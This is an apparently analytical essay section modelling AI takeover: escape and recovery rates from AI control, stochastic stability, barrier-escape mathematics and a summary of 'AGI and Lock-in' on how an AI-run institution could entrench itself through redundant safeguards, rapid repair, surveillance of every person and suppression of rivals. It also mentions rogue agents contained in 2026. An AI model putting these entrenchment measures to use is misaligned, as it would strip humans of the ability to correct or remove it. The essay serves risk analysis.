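The size of r does affect how long the outcome takes to settle. With σ and λ at 0.01 and both r and μ at 0.0001 per year, the chance of having reached S is 43% after 100 years, 52% after 1,000 and 63% after 10,000, and it eventually approaches 67%. Without recovery, it would be 43% after 100 years and 50% after 1,000, and would stay there. The rounded figures at 100 years therefore show no benefit from recovery, although recovery eventually raises the chance of reaching S by about 17 percentage points.

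How much recovery helps also depends on σ. If the rate of securing control is a tenth of the rate of losing it, the chance of ending in S is only 1/2 even when r is 9μ. If σ is zero and μ is positive, extinction is certain in the long run, and recovery only delays it.

### Very small rates and very long times

When μ is zero, the share of worlds that eventually reach S jumps at r = 0. If r is also zero, half of all worlds reach S and the other half stay in A forever, but with any positive r, all of them eventually reach S. The answer therefore depends on the order in which a modeller takes two limits. Letting r go to zero and then time go to infinity gives 1/2, while the reverse order gives 1.

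The reason is that r and t matter mainly through their product. With σ and λ at 0.01, nearly every world has gone to S or A within a few centuries, about half to each. After that, worlds leave A at rate r. Half of the returns lead on to S and half lead back to A, so for small r the chance of having reached S by time t is roughly

```
1 − (1/2)·e^(−rt/2)
```

This is 50.2% if rt is 0.01, 69.7% if rt is 1 and 99.7% if rt is 10. Taking r to zero at a fixed time makes rt zero, and taking time to infinity at a fixed r makes rt infinite. Both calculations are correct, but they describe different situations. "A very small recovery rate over a very long time" could mean either of them or anything in between, so the percentage can't be calculated without a value for rt.

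A fixed positive extinction rate μ removes the jump. As r shrinks, more worlds in A die out before they can recover, and the chance of ending in S falls smoothly to 1/2 in either order of limits. The jump returns if μ shrinks along with r. For example, if r is always nine times μ, that chance is 10/11 however small both rates become, but it is 1/2 if both are exactly zero. Setting both rates to zero because they are small therefore discards their ratio, which determines the long-run outcome.

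Outcomes over long and infinite times also differ in Sandholm's models of large populations whose members revise their behaviour at random moments. Up to any fixed date, a population follows its expected path as closely as desired if it is large enough. This theorem cannot extend to infinite time if every kind of switch between behaviours always has some chance of occurring, because the population will then visit every possible state infinitely often. A model that ignores rare events can therefore be very accurate for a thousand years and still be wrong about the long run.

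### Small errors and the choice of convention

Game theorists studied this problem in the early 1990s by adding small random errors to models of conventions, which are patterns of behaviour that suit each person as long as the others follow them. In *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Foster and Young (1990) defined stability for a system under continual random disturbance. A state is stochastically stable if the system still spends a substantial share of its time there as the disturbances become vanishingly small. This differs from an attractor, which is a state that an undisturbed system settles into, and a system may have several attractors. It also differs from an evolutionarily stable strategy, which rare alternatives cannot displace once everyone uses it.

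In 1993, Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, used small errors to predict which of several conventions a population would follow in the long run. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) illustrates this reasoning with a game in which each player chooses option 1 or option 2 and uses it against everyone else. Two players get 8 each if both choose option 1, and 6 each if both choose option 2. If they choose differently, the one who chose option 1 gets nothing and the other gets 4. In every round, each player picks the best reply to the others' previous choices.

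Option 2 is the better reply once more than 40% of the other players use it. Without errors, everyone ends up on the same option and stays there, so "all 1" and "all 2" are both absorbing. If each player independently makes the wrong choice with probability 0.01 per round, a population of ten needs four simultaneous errors to move from "all 1" to "all 2", but seven to move back. The chances of these per round are about 2 in a million and 1 in a trillion, respectively. The population therefore spends more than a million times as long in "all 2", although everyone would be better off in "all 1". As the error rate goes to zero, the share of time in "all 2" tends to 100%.

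Bergin and Lipman then drop the assumption that errors are equally likely everywhere. If errors represent experiments, players in "all 1" have little reason to make them, because they already get the highest payoff in the game. Suppose the error rate is 0.0001 when most players use option 1 and 0.01 otherwise. The chance of leaving "all 1" is now about 2 in 100 trillion per round, and the prediction reverses even though both error rates are small, with the population spending roughly 55 times as long in "all 1" as in "all 2".

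They prove that this holds in general. Whatever effect errors have on behaviour, suitably chosen small error rates can bring the long-run outcome arbitrarily close to any long-run outcome of the error-free model, including any split of time between the two conventions. Predicting the long-run outcome therefore requires assumptions about how error rates differ between states, not just the assumption that errors are rare.

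The original prediction still holds in the standard models if all the error rates shrink in fixed proportion to one another. For example, making errors half as likely in "all 1" as elsewhere does not make up for needing four errors instead of seven once the rates are small enough. The reversal requires one rate to shrink faster than the other, as when one is the square of the other.

A takeover model with one arrow from A to H₂ and one arrow back does not distinguish the two transitions by how many errors each needs, so the ratio of r to λ₂ determines the long-run outcome. If r is ten times λ₂, AI control takes up 9.1% of the long run, whether λ₂ is one in a thousand years or one in a billion. If a modeller instead assumes that escape needs several failures at once and a new takeover needs only one, r shrinks much faster than λ₂ as failures become rarer, and the long-run share of AI control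 approaches 100%.

The long-run convention can also depend on how errors arise. In one of Sandholm's examples, 100 agents choose between hunting hare, which always yields a payoff of 2, and hunting stag, which yields 7 multiplied by the square of the share of agents who hunt stag. Hunting stag is worthwhile once about 53% of them do it. If agents make errors at the same rate however much payoff they lose, the population spends nearly all its time with at least 88 agents hunting hare. If errors that lose more payoff are less likely, it spends virtually all its time with all 100 hunting stag. Leaving the stag convention takes fewer errors than leaving the hare convention, but it is harder in this second case because those errors lose much more payoff.

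For an AI regime, this means that the number of steps needed to overthrow it is not enough to predict how long it will last. A regime that falls after three failures may last longer than one that falls after ten, if it can make each of the three extremely unlikely. The regime's history may matter too. Bergin and Lipman report Lawrence Blume's finding that a model can have several long-run outcomes if the error rate in a state falls quickly with the number of earlier visits to it. Whichever state the system happens to visit often at the start then becomes hard to leave.

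The waiting times in these models can be very long. With ten players and the original error rate of 0.01, the population takes about 500,000 rounds on average to leave "all 1" and over 800 billion to leave "all 2". A stochastically stable state is where the system will be found eventually, but that may take too long to matter in practice.

In these models, the long-run outcome can also depend on which limit is taken first, the error rate going to zero or the population going to infinity. In another of Sandholm's examples, agents copy successful opponents and occasionally switch at random, and the payoffs favour a mixture in which two-thirds use one of the two options. With 10,000 agents and fairly frequent random switches, the share using that option stays close to 63%. With 100 agents and extremely rare random switches, Sandholm's formula implies that everyone uses it about four-fifths of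 the time. Once chance has eliminated the other option, nobody is left using it for others to copy, so only a random switch can bring it back.

Sandholm (2012), in *Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents*, resolves the conflict by adding at least one agent for each option who never switches. Every option then always has someone to copy, so the two orders agree. They also agree without committed agents in the two-strategy models in *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability* (2010), where agents follow *noisy best response* (choosing the better option, with some errors). Whether the order matters therefore has to be checked in each model.

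### When a model can leave out the escape rate

Many questions about takeover concern a fixed horizon of T years, and a sufficiently small escape rate makes no practical difference to their answers. At a constant escape rate of ε per year, the chance that an AI regime ends within T years is less than εT. If εT is below 0.01, for example, that chance is below 1%.

If the two versions of a model, with and without an escape rate, use the same random draws, their histories are identical until the first escape. More than 99% of runs have no escape before T, so the probability of any event up to T differs by less than one percentage point between the versions.

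| Horizon T | The absorbing version is accurate to within one point if ε is below |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.0001 per year |
| 1,000 years | 0.00001 per year |
| 1 million years | 0.00000001 per year |

In the two-state example at the start, ε equals r, so εT is 0.01 after a century. The actual gap was only about 0.3 points, below the limit of 1 point, because most takeovers happen some way into the century, which leaves less time for escape. If a question depends only on whether humans have regained control, and not on which AI regime is in power, the test can use r instead of ε.

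An error of one percentage point can matter. If AI systems take over this century, the absorbing version gives humans exactly zero chance of being back in control by the end of it, when the true chance might be half a percent. Someone deciding whether to preserve tools for a future recovery would need to know about that half percent. The test also doesn't limit the error in totals that run past T, such as the expected number of future human lives. If ε is uncertain, a cautious modeller should apply the test to its highest plausible value.

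With an infinite horizon, no positive ε passes the test, but r may still be small enough relative to μ to ignore. If r/(r + μ) is below 0.01, fewer than 1% of spells of AI control end in recovery. By the same side-by-side argument, deleting the recovery arrow then changes the chance of ending in S by less than one percentage point. If μ is zero, the ratio is 1 for any positive r, so r cannot be ignored on these grounds.

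### What a regime looks like before it ends

The test assumes that ε is constant, although a real AI regime would pass through many conditions. If we started a million copies of the same regime and removed each copy when its control ended, the mix of conditions among the remaining copies would at first reflect how they began. After a while the mix would stop changing, even though the number of copies would keep falling. This steady mix is the quasi-stationary distribution.

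A system that starts in this mix has an exponential exit time. Fernandez, Manzo and colleagues (2014), in *Conditioned, Quasi-Stationary, Restricted Measures and Escape from Metastable States*, cite this as a classical result that needs no correction or approximation, and the argument for it is short. After s years the surviving copies have the same mix as at the start, so their chance of lasting another t years is the same as it was for a new copy:

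```
chance of lasting s + t years
    = (chance of lasting s years) × (chance of lasting t years)
```

A survival chance that starts at 1 and falls over time can satisfy this for every s and t only if it equals e^(−εt) for some constant ε. This constant is the average exit rate over the mix, though individual conditions can have very different exit rates.

*A Quasi-Stationary Approach to Metastability in a System of Spiking Neurons* (André and Pouzat, 2024) simulates a network of 50 neurons that keep one another active, but whose activity cannot restart once it has died out. Two runs began in the same state and differed only in their random numbers. Both fired steadily at about 375 spikes per unit of time. One fell silent abruptly after 13 units, and the other was still active when the simulation ended at 50. An observer who measured the overall activity after 10 units could not have told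 which network would fall silent first.

A system is metastable only if it settles into its quasi-stationary distribution much faster than it escapes. Having such a distribution is not enough, because any finite system that can move among all its non-absorbing states before it escapes has one, even if it usually escapes at once.

Fernandez and colleagues turn this requirement into three conditions under which the exit time is close to exponential:

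- From any starting point, the system soon either leaves or reaches a core region.
- Leaving from the core takes much longer than that.
- Once in the core, the system forgets where it started well before it leaves.

A system can meet all of these conditions without a force holding it in place. In one example, someone shuffles a pack of cards by repeatedly moving the top card to a random position. The time until a well-shuffled pack reaches one particular order is close to exponentially distributed, because that order is one of so many. AI control could likewise persist without an active defence if ending it required a rare combination of circumstances.

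These results need a clear boundary between being in the state and having left it, which may be hard to draw if humans keep formal authority while AI systems determine their options. In *Quasi-Stationary Distributions of Non-Absorbing Markov Chains*, Fernandez, Manzo and colleagues (2024) replace the moment of exit with a random time at which the system has reached its overall equilibrium. The resulting settled mix can depend on where the system started. They prove that it exists for reversible chains, which look the same whether time runs forwards or backwards, and give examples of other chains that cycle instead of settling. Most takeover models are not reversible because they have no transition out of extinction.

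The period before an AI regime's rate of falling settles can matter more than the settled rate. Suppose, for illustration, that every new regime is shaky. A shaky regime falls at a rate of 0.02 per year and consolidates at 0.1 per year. A consolidated regime falls at 0.0001 per year and becomes shaky again at 0.001 per year. Within a few decades, the share of surviving regimes that are shaky settles at 0.8%. Surviving regimes then fall at an overall rate of 0.000265 per year, or one fall in about 3,800 years, and shaky regimes account for 63% of the falls.

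A new regime has a 17% chance of falling within 30 years, almost all of it from the initial shaky period. A modeller who used the settled rate for those 30 years would miss this risk, because εT would be 0.008 and the regime would pass the test. The modeller can correct this by counting a takeover as entry into A only when the regime first consolidates. In this example, one new regime in six falls before that point, so a takeover rate of 0.01 per year for all seizures of power becomes about 0.0083 for entry into A. After consolidation, a constant ε of 0.000265 is very close to the true rate.

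## Deriving an escape rate from a mechanism

All the escape rates so far are illustrative. To justify one, a modeller has to say what keeps AI in control and what would have to go wrong for that control to end. This replaces one unknown number with several, such as how often a defence fails and how long it takes to repair. Nobody knows those numbers for an AI regime either, but critics can dispute them one at a time.

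### Safeguards that must fail in the same year

Suppose an AI regime relies on several safeguards, such as backup copies of its software, guarded power stations and control of weapons, and falls only if all of them fail in the same year. Each safeguard independently has a 10% chance of failing in any year, and the regime restores any that fail by the start of the next year. With three safeguards, the yearly chance that all fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001, so the mean wait for an escape is about 1,000 years. With six, it is about a million years.

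Small changes to the inputs have large effects. If each safeguard has a 20% chance of failing instead of 10%, six safeguards hold for only about 15,600 years on average. Faster repair also lengthens the wait. If a regime with three safeguards restores every failed one by the start of the next month, all three have to fail in the same month, and the mean wait rises from 1,000 to about 125,000 years.

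These long waits also depend on the safeguards failing independently. An event that defeats all the safeguards at once is called a common cause. For example, if copies of a single AI system run every safeguard, one flaw in that system could disable them all. Suppose such an event has a chance of 0.0001 per year.

| Number of safeguards | Mean wait, independent failures only | Mean wait with the common cause |
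|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 years | 910 years |
| 4 | 10,000 years | 5,000 years |
| 6 | 1 million years | 9,900 years |
| 12 | 1 trillion years | 10,000 years |

The common cause adds 0.0001 per year to the escape rate however many safeguards the regime has, so the mean wait cannot exceed 10,000 years. With six safeguards, the common cause accounts for 99% of escapes. A modeller then has little to gain from a better estimate of the 10% and should work on estimating the 0.0001 instead. Monthly repair doesn't help much either. With three safeguards, it raises the mean wait to about 9,300 years, compared with 125,000 if there were no common cause.

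The calculation gives the escape rate ε, not the recovery rate r. An event violent enough to defeat every safeguard might also leave few people able to govern, so a smaller share of common-cause escapes than of other escapes could restore human control.

### Barriers and noise

Physicists and chemists have a more general way to calculate escape times. Picture a particle in a valley. Random kicks push it about, and the slope pulls it back towards the valley floor. To reach the next valley, it needs an unusual run of kicks that carries it over the pass between them. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews the mathematics of this problem. When the noise is weak, the mean escape time is roughly

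```
C · e^(B/N)
```

where B is the barrier (the height of the lowest pass above the valley floor), N is the strength of the noise and C is a length of time that depends on the shape of the landscape.

The mean escape time depends far more on B/N than on C. Raising B/N from 10 to 20 multiplies it by e^10, or about 22,000. If C is one year, the mean escape time goes from about 22,000 years to about 485 million. Doubling C only doubles it. In one dimension, C is longer if the valley floor and the top of the pass are flatter. With more dimensions, a pass that is broader from side to side makes C shorter, since more routes lead across it. The exponential part of the formula goes back to the chemists van 't Hoff and Arrhenius, and Eyring and Kramers later worked out C. Mathematicians completed a full proof only in 2004.

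Because the escape time grows exponentially with B/N, even an argument that puts B/N between 10 and 20 leaves the escape time uncertain by a factor of about 22,000.

Kramers' law also assumes a landscape in which every state of the system has a height. Freidlin and Wentzell removed this assumption around 1970 by assigning each possible path out of the valley a number called its action. The action is half the squared difference between the path's velocity and the velocity the system would have without noise, integrated over time. It is zero for a path the system would follow without noise and large for one that goes against the system's tendencies. The smallest action among all paths out then takes the place of the barrier height.

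The proof divides time into windows of equal length and treats each one as an attempt to escape. In each window, the chance of escape is small. It shrinks exponentially as the minimum action needed to escape, which measures how hard the noise must push against the system's usual motion, rises relative to the noise level. After a failed attempt, the system returns to roughly where it began, so the next window is a new attempt with the same chance. If that chance is one in a thousand, escape takes about a thousand windows on average.

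The safeguards example has the same structure, with each year as one attempt. A failure chance of 0.1 is about e^(−2.3), so each independent safeguard adds 2.3 to B/N, and six add 13.8. The common cause, which has a chance of 0.0001, is a route out of the same valley with a B/N of only 9.2. Freidlin and Wentzell also proved that, if one exit point has the lowest barrier, nearly all escapes happen close to it once the noise is weak enough. The modeller's task is therefore to find the easiest route out, because harder routes barely change the escape rate.

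Most takeover models would not be reversible in the sense defined earlier, and the original formula for C applies only to reversible systems. *Generalisation of the Eyring-Kramers transition rate formula to irreversible diffusion processes* (Bouchet and Reygner, 2015) derives a counterpart for irreversible ones. *Metastability for general dynamics with rare transitions* (Cirillo, Nardi and Sohier, 2018) treats chains with a finite number of states, which is the form a takeover model usually has. It gives each state a height, which is greater the more rarely the chain visits that state in the long run. The height of a move is the height of its starting state plus a measure of how unlikely the move is from there. Each route out of the metastable state has a highest move, and the typical escape time depends on how far the lowest of these highest moves is above the metastable state.

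In such a chain, the barrier's height depends partly on how quickly damage is repaired. Suppose an intact regime suffers serious damage at a rate of 0.01 per year, and a damaged regime falls at a rate of 0.001 per year. If repair takes an average of one year, the regime's mean lifetime is about 101,000 years. If repair takes an average of ten years, the mean lifetime falls to about 11,000 years. Faster repair raises the barrier by making the damaged state rarer, even though the other two rates are the same.

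### A population locked into the worse option

A social arrangement may persist because each member would lose by being the only one to leave it. Holehouse and Pollitt (2022), in *Non-equilibrium time-dependent solution to discrete choice with social interactions*, calculate how long a population can stay stuck for this reason. They start from a model by the economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf, who had solved it only for the long run.

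Each agent in the model chooses left or right, for instance between two technologies. An outside influence of strength F, such as a lower price, favours right. A second influence, of strength J, favours whichever option is more common, perhaps because it has better infrastructure. Agents reconsider at random moments. They cannot look ahead, so they usually pick the option that is better for them right then, but they sometimes pick the other one. If J is larger than F, a population that starts on the left can get stuck there, even though left is the worse option, because an agent who switches alone is worse off. The same thing happens in Bergin and Lipman's game.

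Escape again requires many agents to choose against their immediate interest at about the same time. For a large population of agents who rarely make such choices, the mean escape times grow roughly in proportion to

```
leaving the worse option:    e^(n·(1 − F/J))
leaving the better option:   e^(n·(1 + F/J))
```

where n is the number of agents. If F is a tenth of J, ten more agents multiply the wait to leave the worse option by about 8,100 and the wait to leave the better one by about 60,000. Population size has this effect because individual choices average out. The more agents there are, the less the average choice fluctuates, so a larger n works like a smaller N in Kramers' law.

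The waits are long even for small groups. With 50 agents and a fairly weak pull towards the majority, the population approached its long-run mix of outcomes on a time scale of about 1,289 units, where one unit is roughly the time an agent takes to make a clearly worthwhile switch. With 50 agents and a stronger pull, the probabilities looked the same after 10 billion units as after 10. The waiting time also grew roughly exponentially with the agents' degree of altruism. Agents who cared about everyone's benefit as well as their own were more reluctant to leave the majority, because leaving also hurts those who remain.

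An AI regime might have a similar structure if it consisted of many AI systems, each of which did best by supporting the regime as long as most of the others supported it. The model would then suggest that the coalition's lifetime grows exponentially with its size. But this depends on members choosing independently. Copies of one AI system that receive the same information may all change course together, so a million copies could be equivalent to only a few independent members, or even one.

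In the model, every agent also influences every other agent equally. Holehouse and Pollitt warn that this is a poor assumption where close ties matter, as with children who grow up in religious households. In a loosely connected population, a small group might switch first and the change might then spread, so the size of the whole population could matter much less than the formula implies.

A lock-in can also end without a lucky run of choices if F grows larger than J. Each agent then benefits from leaving the worse option, so they leave one by one. A modeller who thinks AI control is most likely to end through such a change in circumstances needs a rate for those changes instead of a barrier formula.

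Holehouse and Pollitt also tested whether they could recover F and J from simulated data. When a simulated population stayed with one option throughout, their estimates were badly wrong even after long observation, because many combinations of F and J are consistent with a population that never switches. The estimates improved considerably when the population had visited both options. Anyone trying to infer the strength of an AI regime's barrier would face the same difficulty if the regime had never fallen.

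### Whether the formulas fit an AI regime

Kramers' law assumes that the strength of the noise and the depth of the valley stay constant, however long the particle has been in the valley. An AI regime could change both. It could maintain and deepen the valley by repairing its defences and improving them after each attack, and it could weaken the noise by watching for disturbances and suppressing them early.

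The Freidlin–Wentzell approach can handle noise whose strength depends on the state of the system, as Berglund notes, and repair at a fixed speed can be part of the barrier. But if the regime keeps learning, B/N has no single value, and the formula gives at best the escape rate at a particular date. This could matter a great deal because the escape rate falls exponentially as B/N rises. Each time the regime raises B/N by 2.3, its escape rate falls by a factor of ten.

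A regime may be unable to remove some disturbances. Natural disasters would still occur. Rival AI systems could emerge, and parts of the regime could come into conflict with each other, perhaps using the same tools that suppress outside threats. Opponents also make escape more likely than random noise does, because they can look for the lowest pass out of the current state and push towards it instead of pushing in every direction. Better repair reduces the harm that disturbances do, but doesn't necessarily make them rarer. In the model of evolution in *Evolution with recombination as a Metropolis-Hastings sampling procedure* (Poulton, Altenberg and Watkins, 2023), error-correcting codes in the genome let a population keep the same fitness under weaker selection, but mutations still arise.

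The size of the largest shocks also matters. Imkeller and Pavlyukevich (2004), in *First exit times of solutions of non-linear stochastic differential equations*, study systems with heavy-tailed noise, in which very large kicks are rare but much more common than Kramers' law assumes. The chance of a kick larger than x falls only as 1/x^α, where α is between 0 and 2. When this noise is weak, the system almost always leaves in one jump, not through a run of small kicks. If the edge of the valley is the same distance d away on both sides, and s is the scale of the noise, their result becomes

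```
mean escape time ≈ (α/2) · (d/s)^α
```

This formula depends on the distance a jump must cover, not on the height of the barrier, because a long enough jump clears the barrier however high it is.

Physicist Peter Ditlevsen found noise of this kind in a Greenland ice record of past climate, which includes abrupt warmings of 5–10°C within a few decades. He estimated α at about 1.75. With that value, halving the size of the shocks makes the mean wait 3.4 times as long. In Kramers' law, N grows with the square of the size of the kicks, so halving them would raise B/N from 10 to 40 and multiply the wait by about 10 trillion.

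*The first exit problem of reaction-diffusion equations for small multiplicative Lévy noise* (2017) finds that escape times still follow a power law, not an exponential, when the strength of the shocks depends on the state of the system. A regime that only weakened the shocks reaching it would therefore gain much less than Kramers' law suggests. To gain that much, it would have to rule out the very largest shocks. Nobody has data on whether threats to an AI regime would be heavy-tailed, so a modeller who uses the exponential formula should at least state the assumption that they are not.

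### Escape rates that fall as control deepens

If a regime does keep improving its position, its escape rate ε depends on its age t. Multiplying together its chances of surviving each short interval gives

```
chance of no escape by age t = e^(−S)

S = the escape rate summed from age 0 to age t
```

For a rate that changes continuously, S is the area under its curve. If the rate is constant, S is εt and the formula reduces to e^(−εt).

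If the rate starts at 0.01 per year and B/N rises by 0.02 every year, then ε(t) = 0.01·e^(−0.02t), which halves about every 35 years. The integral of this rate over all time is 0.01/0.02, or 0.5, so the chance that the regime never falls is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. Of the 39% of regimes that fall, about nine in ten do so in the first century.

This regime is not absorbing when it begins, since it has a 39% chance of ever ending. If it is still in power after 100 years, the chance that it will ever fall is 6.5%, and after 200 years the chance is 0.9%. The chance never reaches zero, and the rate matrix never has a row of zeros for AI control. An auditor who looked only for such a row would therefore miss that most of these regimes are permanent.

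The result is different if the rate falls more slowly. Suppose that ε(t) = a/(b + t), where a and b are positive constants. The chance of no escape by age t is then

```
(b/(b + t))^a
```

This tends to zero as t grows, so the regime is certain to fall eventually. The mean wait is b/(a − 1) if a is greater than 1 and infinite if a is 1 or less. All four regimes in the following table start with an escape rate of 0.01 per year.

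| Escape rate at age t | Still in power after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 1 million years | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 0.005% | Almost 0% | 100 years |
| 2/(200 + t) | 44% | 2.8% | 0.000004% | 200 years |
| 1/(100 + t) | 50% | 9.1% | 0.01% | Infinite |
| 0.01·e^(−0.02t) | 65% | 61% | 61% | Infinite |

A regime can be certain to fall and still have an infinite mean lifetime. With the rate 1/(100 + t), half of all regimes fall within a century, but one in ten lasts more than 900 years, one in a hundred more than 9,900, and one in a thousand more than 99,900. Each of these groups is a tenth the size of the last but survives about ten times as long, so each adds about as much to the average, and the total has no limit. In the last row, the mean is infinite simply because 61% of the regimes never fall.

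The dividing line at a = 1 matters little over the next thousand years. If b is 100, raising a from 1 to 1.01 reduces the mean wait from infinity to 10,000 years, but it reduces the chance of surviving 1,000 years only from 9.1% to 8.9%.

In these examples, the escape rate falls because each regime becomes harder to remove. The average rate for a group of regimes can also fall because the weakest are removed first, even if no single regime becomes harder to remove.

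### The finite-sum test

Whether a regime can last forever generally depends on the total of its escape rate over all time. If the total is infinite, the regime is certain to fall eventually. If the total is a finite number S, the regime has a probability of e^(−S) of never falling. A rate that shrinks to zero therefore makes permanence possible only if it shrinks fast enough to keep the total finite.

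The same test appears in the theory of simulated annealing, a computer method for finding the lowest point in a landscape with many valleys. The program lets a particle wander under strong noise, then gradually reduces the noise so that the particle settles. If the noise falls too quickly, the particle gets stuck in a valley that isn't the lowest. The same sum determines whether escape from such valleys is certain, which the programmer wants and a regime seeking to last forever would want to prevent.

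Monmarché (2015), in *Hypocoercivity in metastable settings and kinetic simulated annealing*, explains the test in terms of separate attempts to cross a barrier. Each attempt to cross a barrier of height B succeeds with probability roughly e^(−B/N), where N is the noise level. If the noise at attempt k is c/ln k, for a constant c, that attempt succeeds with probability about 1/k^(B/c).

If B is twice c, these chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, starting from the second attempt. They have a finite sum, and the chance that every attempt fails is

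```
(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × ... = 1/2
```

If B equals c, the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum is infinite. The chance of still being trapped after attempt k is exactly 1/k, which shrinks to zero, so the particle eventually gets out.

The test doesn't seem to depend on the details of how the system moves. Fukushima-Kimura, Kawamoto and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical aspects of the Digital Annealer's simulated annealing algorithm*, study a method developed for Fujitsu hardware that chooses its moves differently from ordinary annealing. They prove that it converges under the same condition as ordinary annealing. The probability that it settles on a lowest point tends to 1 if and only if the sum of e^(−B/N) over all steps is infinite, where B is the depth of the deepest valley whose bottom is not a lowest point.

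Even when escape is certain, it can be extremely slow. Monmarché simulated several ways of reducing the noise, with 100 runs of each. Every run got stuck in whatever valley it had reached when the noise fell quickly. With noise that fell slowly enough to pass the test, about 80% of runs were near the lowest point after 100 million steps, and Monmarché estimated that reaching 90% would take about 10 billion steps.

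The safeguards show roughly how much a regime would have to improve to have a chance of lasting forever. Suppose it adds one independent safeguard, again with a 10% yearly failure chance, each time its age increases tenfold. The period from year 1,000 to year 10,000 is ten times as long as the one before it, but the escape rate is a tenth as high. Each period therefore adds the same amount to the escape rate summed over time, which grows without limit, so the regime eventually falls. If the regime adds two safeguards each time, each period adds only a tenth as much as the one before. The sum is then finite, and the regime may never fall.

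Adding two more safeguards between year 1,000 and year 10,000 is not demanding. Permanence is hard because every cause of escape has to pass the test separately. The total escape rate is the sum of the rates from all causes, so if the rate from one cause adds up to infinity over time, the total does too. Suppose that the regime with a 61% chance of lasting forever also faces a common cause at a constant 0.0001 per year. It is now certain to fall eventually, however small the other threats are, and it lasts about 6,100 years on average.

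*An improved variant of simulated annealing that converges under fast cooling* (2019) describes an algorithm designed to use this effect. In ordinary annealing, the rate of leaving a bad state can fall so fast that the particle may stay there forever. In the variant, this rate stays constant as the noise falls, so the particle is certain to escape even if the noise falls quickly.

Whether AI control could be permanent therefore depends on whether any threat to the regime would persist at a rate that did not fall, or fell too slowly to prevent eventual escape. Someone who believes in permanence has to argue that improvements would eventually outpace every threat, including unforeseen ones, because a single lasting threat would make escape certain. If that threat's rate were one in a billion years, however, the certainty of escape would have little practical importance.

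A Markov chain with constant rates cannot include a rate that declines with age, but a modeller can approximate one by splitting state A in two. For example, new regimes could start in A₁, where they fall at a rate of 0.01 per year and move to a deeper state, A₂, at a rate of 0.0154 per year. If A₂ has no exit, 61% of regimes become permanent, as in the declining-rate example, and 36% fall within the first century, compared with 35% in that example. If A₂ has an exit rate of 0.0001 per year, every regime eventually falls.

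## Evidence on how long entrenched control lasts

No AI system has ever held entrenched control over humanity, so nobody can measure the escape rate ε from past cases. AI developers contained rogue agents of their own in 2026, but this shows only that people can recover from early, local failures. Modellers therefore have to rely on arguments about how advanced AI would affect the usual causes of political change, and on records of how long human states and rulers have lasted. These two sources give very different estimates. Empires in one sample lasted 220 years on average, which would put ε near 0.005 per year, while the best-developed argument for stability implies that a regime could last for millions of years.

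### The argument in "AGI and Lock-in"

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It defines AGI as AI that can do all relevant tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any human, so the argument does not need superintelligence. The paper claims that such institutions would be feasible if powerful people tried to build them, but says much less about whether anyone would try.

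They first argue that human institutions gradually lose track of what their founders wanted, because writing records so little of it. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of a new technology. An institution with AGI could store whole minds and consult them about new cases. These might be emulations of human brains, or AI systems that had studied the founders' wishes in detail.

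Digital error correction would keep the stored minds exact. In its simplest form, a computer keeps several copies of the data and restores any damaged part to the majority version. The chance that random damage changes the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies, but only if errors occur independently in each copy. Error correction cannot recover data from a computer that a meteor destroys, so the institution would also keep copies in many places and replace any that it lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy them all.

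The institution also needs AI systems that pursue the stored values. Nobody yet knows how to ensure this, but Finnveden and colleagues think it would be easier for a dominant institution than for today's developers. Human-level systems would be enough, and their values would only have to be close to the founders'. The institution could also ban competing AI systems, which would let it use slow and expensive methods to check its own.

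Values that are right at the start could still drift. An AI system has to keep learning about the world, and if its goals are mixed up with the rest of its knowledge, as they seem to be in humans, learning could change them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several defences:

- The institution can often reset AI systems to an earlier version that it has tested thoroughly.
- For an important decision, it can start several fresh copies of the original system, brief each one differently and have them compare their conclusions.
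- Many systems with slightly different experiences can vote, which removes drift that is effectively random.
- Systems that have learned little can supervise systems that have learned a lot.
- If some argument or discovery keeps causing trouble, the institution can avoid it, and in the extreme case it can halt philosophy and technological progress altogether.

Voting protects well against random drift. For example, if each of 11 copies independently has a 10% chance of having drifted, the chance that most of them have is only 0.03%. But if one argument would persuade every copy exposed to it, voting gives no protection, and the institution has to rely on supervision or on keeping the argument away from its systems.

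Natural disasters would threaten such an institution less than they threaten humans. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions become global catastrophes mainly because they fill the air with dust that blocks sunlight for several years and kills plants. AI systems could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust settled. The Sun will end complex life on Earth in one to two billion years, but by then the institution would have had plenty of time to spread to other solar systems.

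In the last part of their argument, which concerns rivals, Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution has uncontested military and economic dominance and wants to keep it. Loyal AI systems do all of its essential work, so humans cannot harm it by going on strike. It could assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, and the price was likely to fall. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a competitor of similar strength or escaping into space.

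### Exceptions and levels of confidence

Finnveden and colleagues name three things that could end even a dominant institution. It could meet an alien civilisation that was already as powerful. It would eventually run out of usable resources, as the second law of thermodynamics implies. Some physical event could disrupt the whole universe, although they know of none that standard cosmology predicts. They think aliens are the most likely of the three to upset a stable order, but in the models they cite, the first sighting of another civilisation is billions of years away. A threat that arrives once in a billion years adds only 0.000000001 per year to ε.

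They consider the claims about storing values and preventing disruption solid, but they are less sure that AI systems could reliably pursue the stored values without drifting. They know of no credible objection to total stability, though they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could simply stop changing. Leaving aside aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. More cautiously, they say the arguments justify at least a 20% probability that such a society is feasible.

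To get a survival probability for a particular regime from these figures, a modeller also has to estimate how likely an AI regime is to build such an institution. For example, if million-year stability is feasible with probability 0.9, and an AI regime would achieve it with probability 0.5 if it were feasible, the regime has a 45% chance of being this stable. The modeller needs another source for the escape rate in the remaining 55% of cases.

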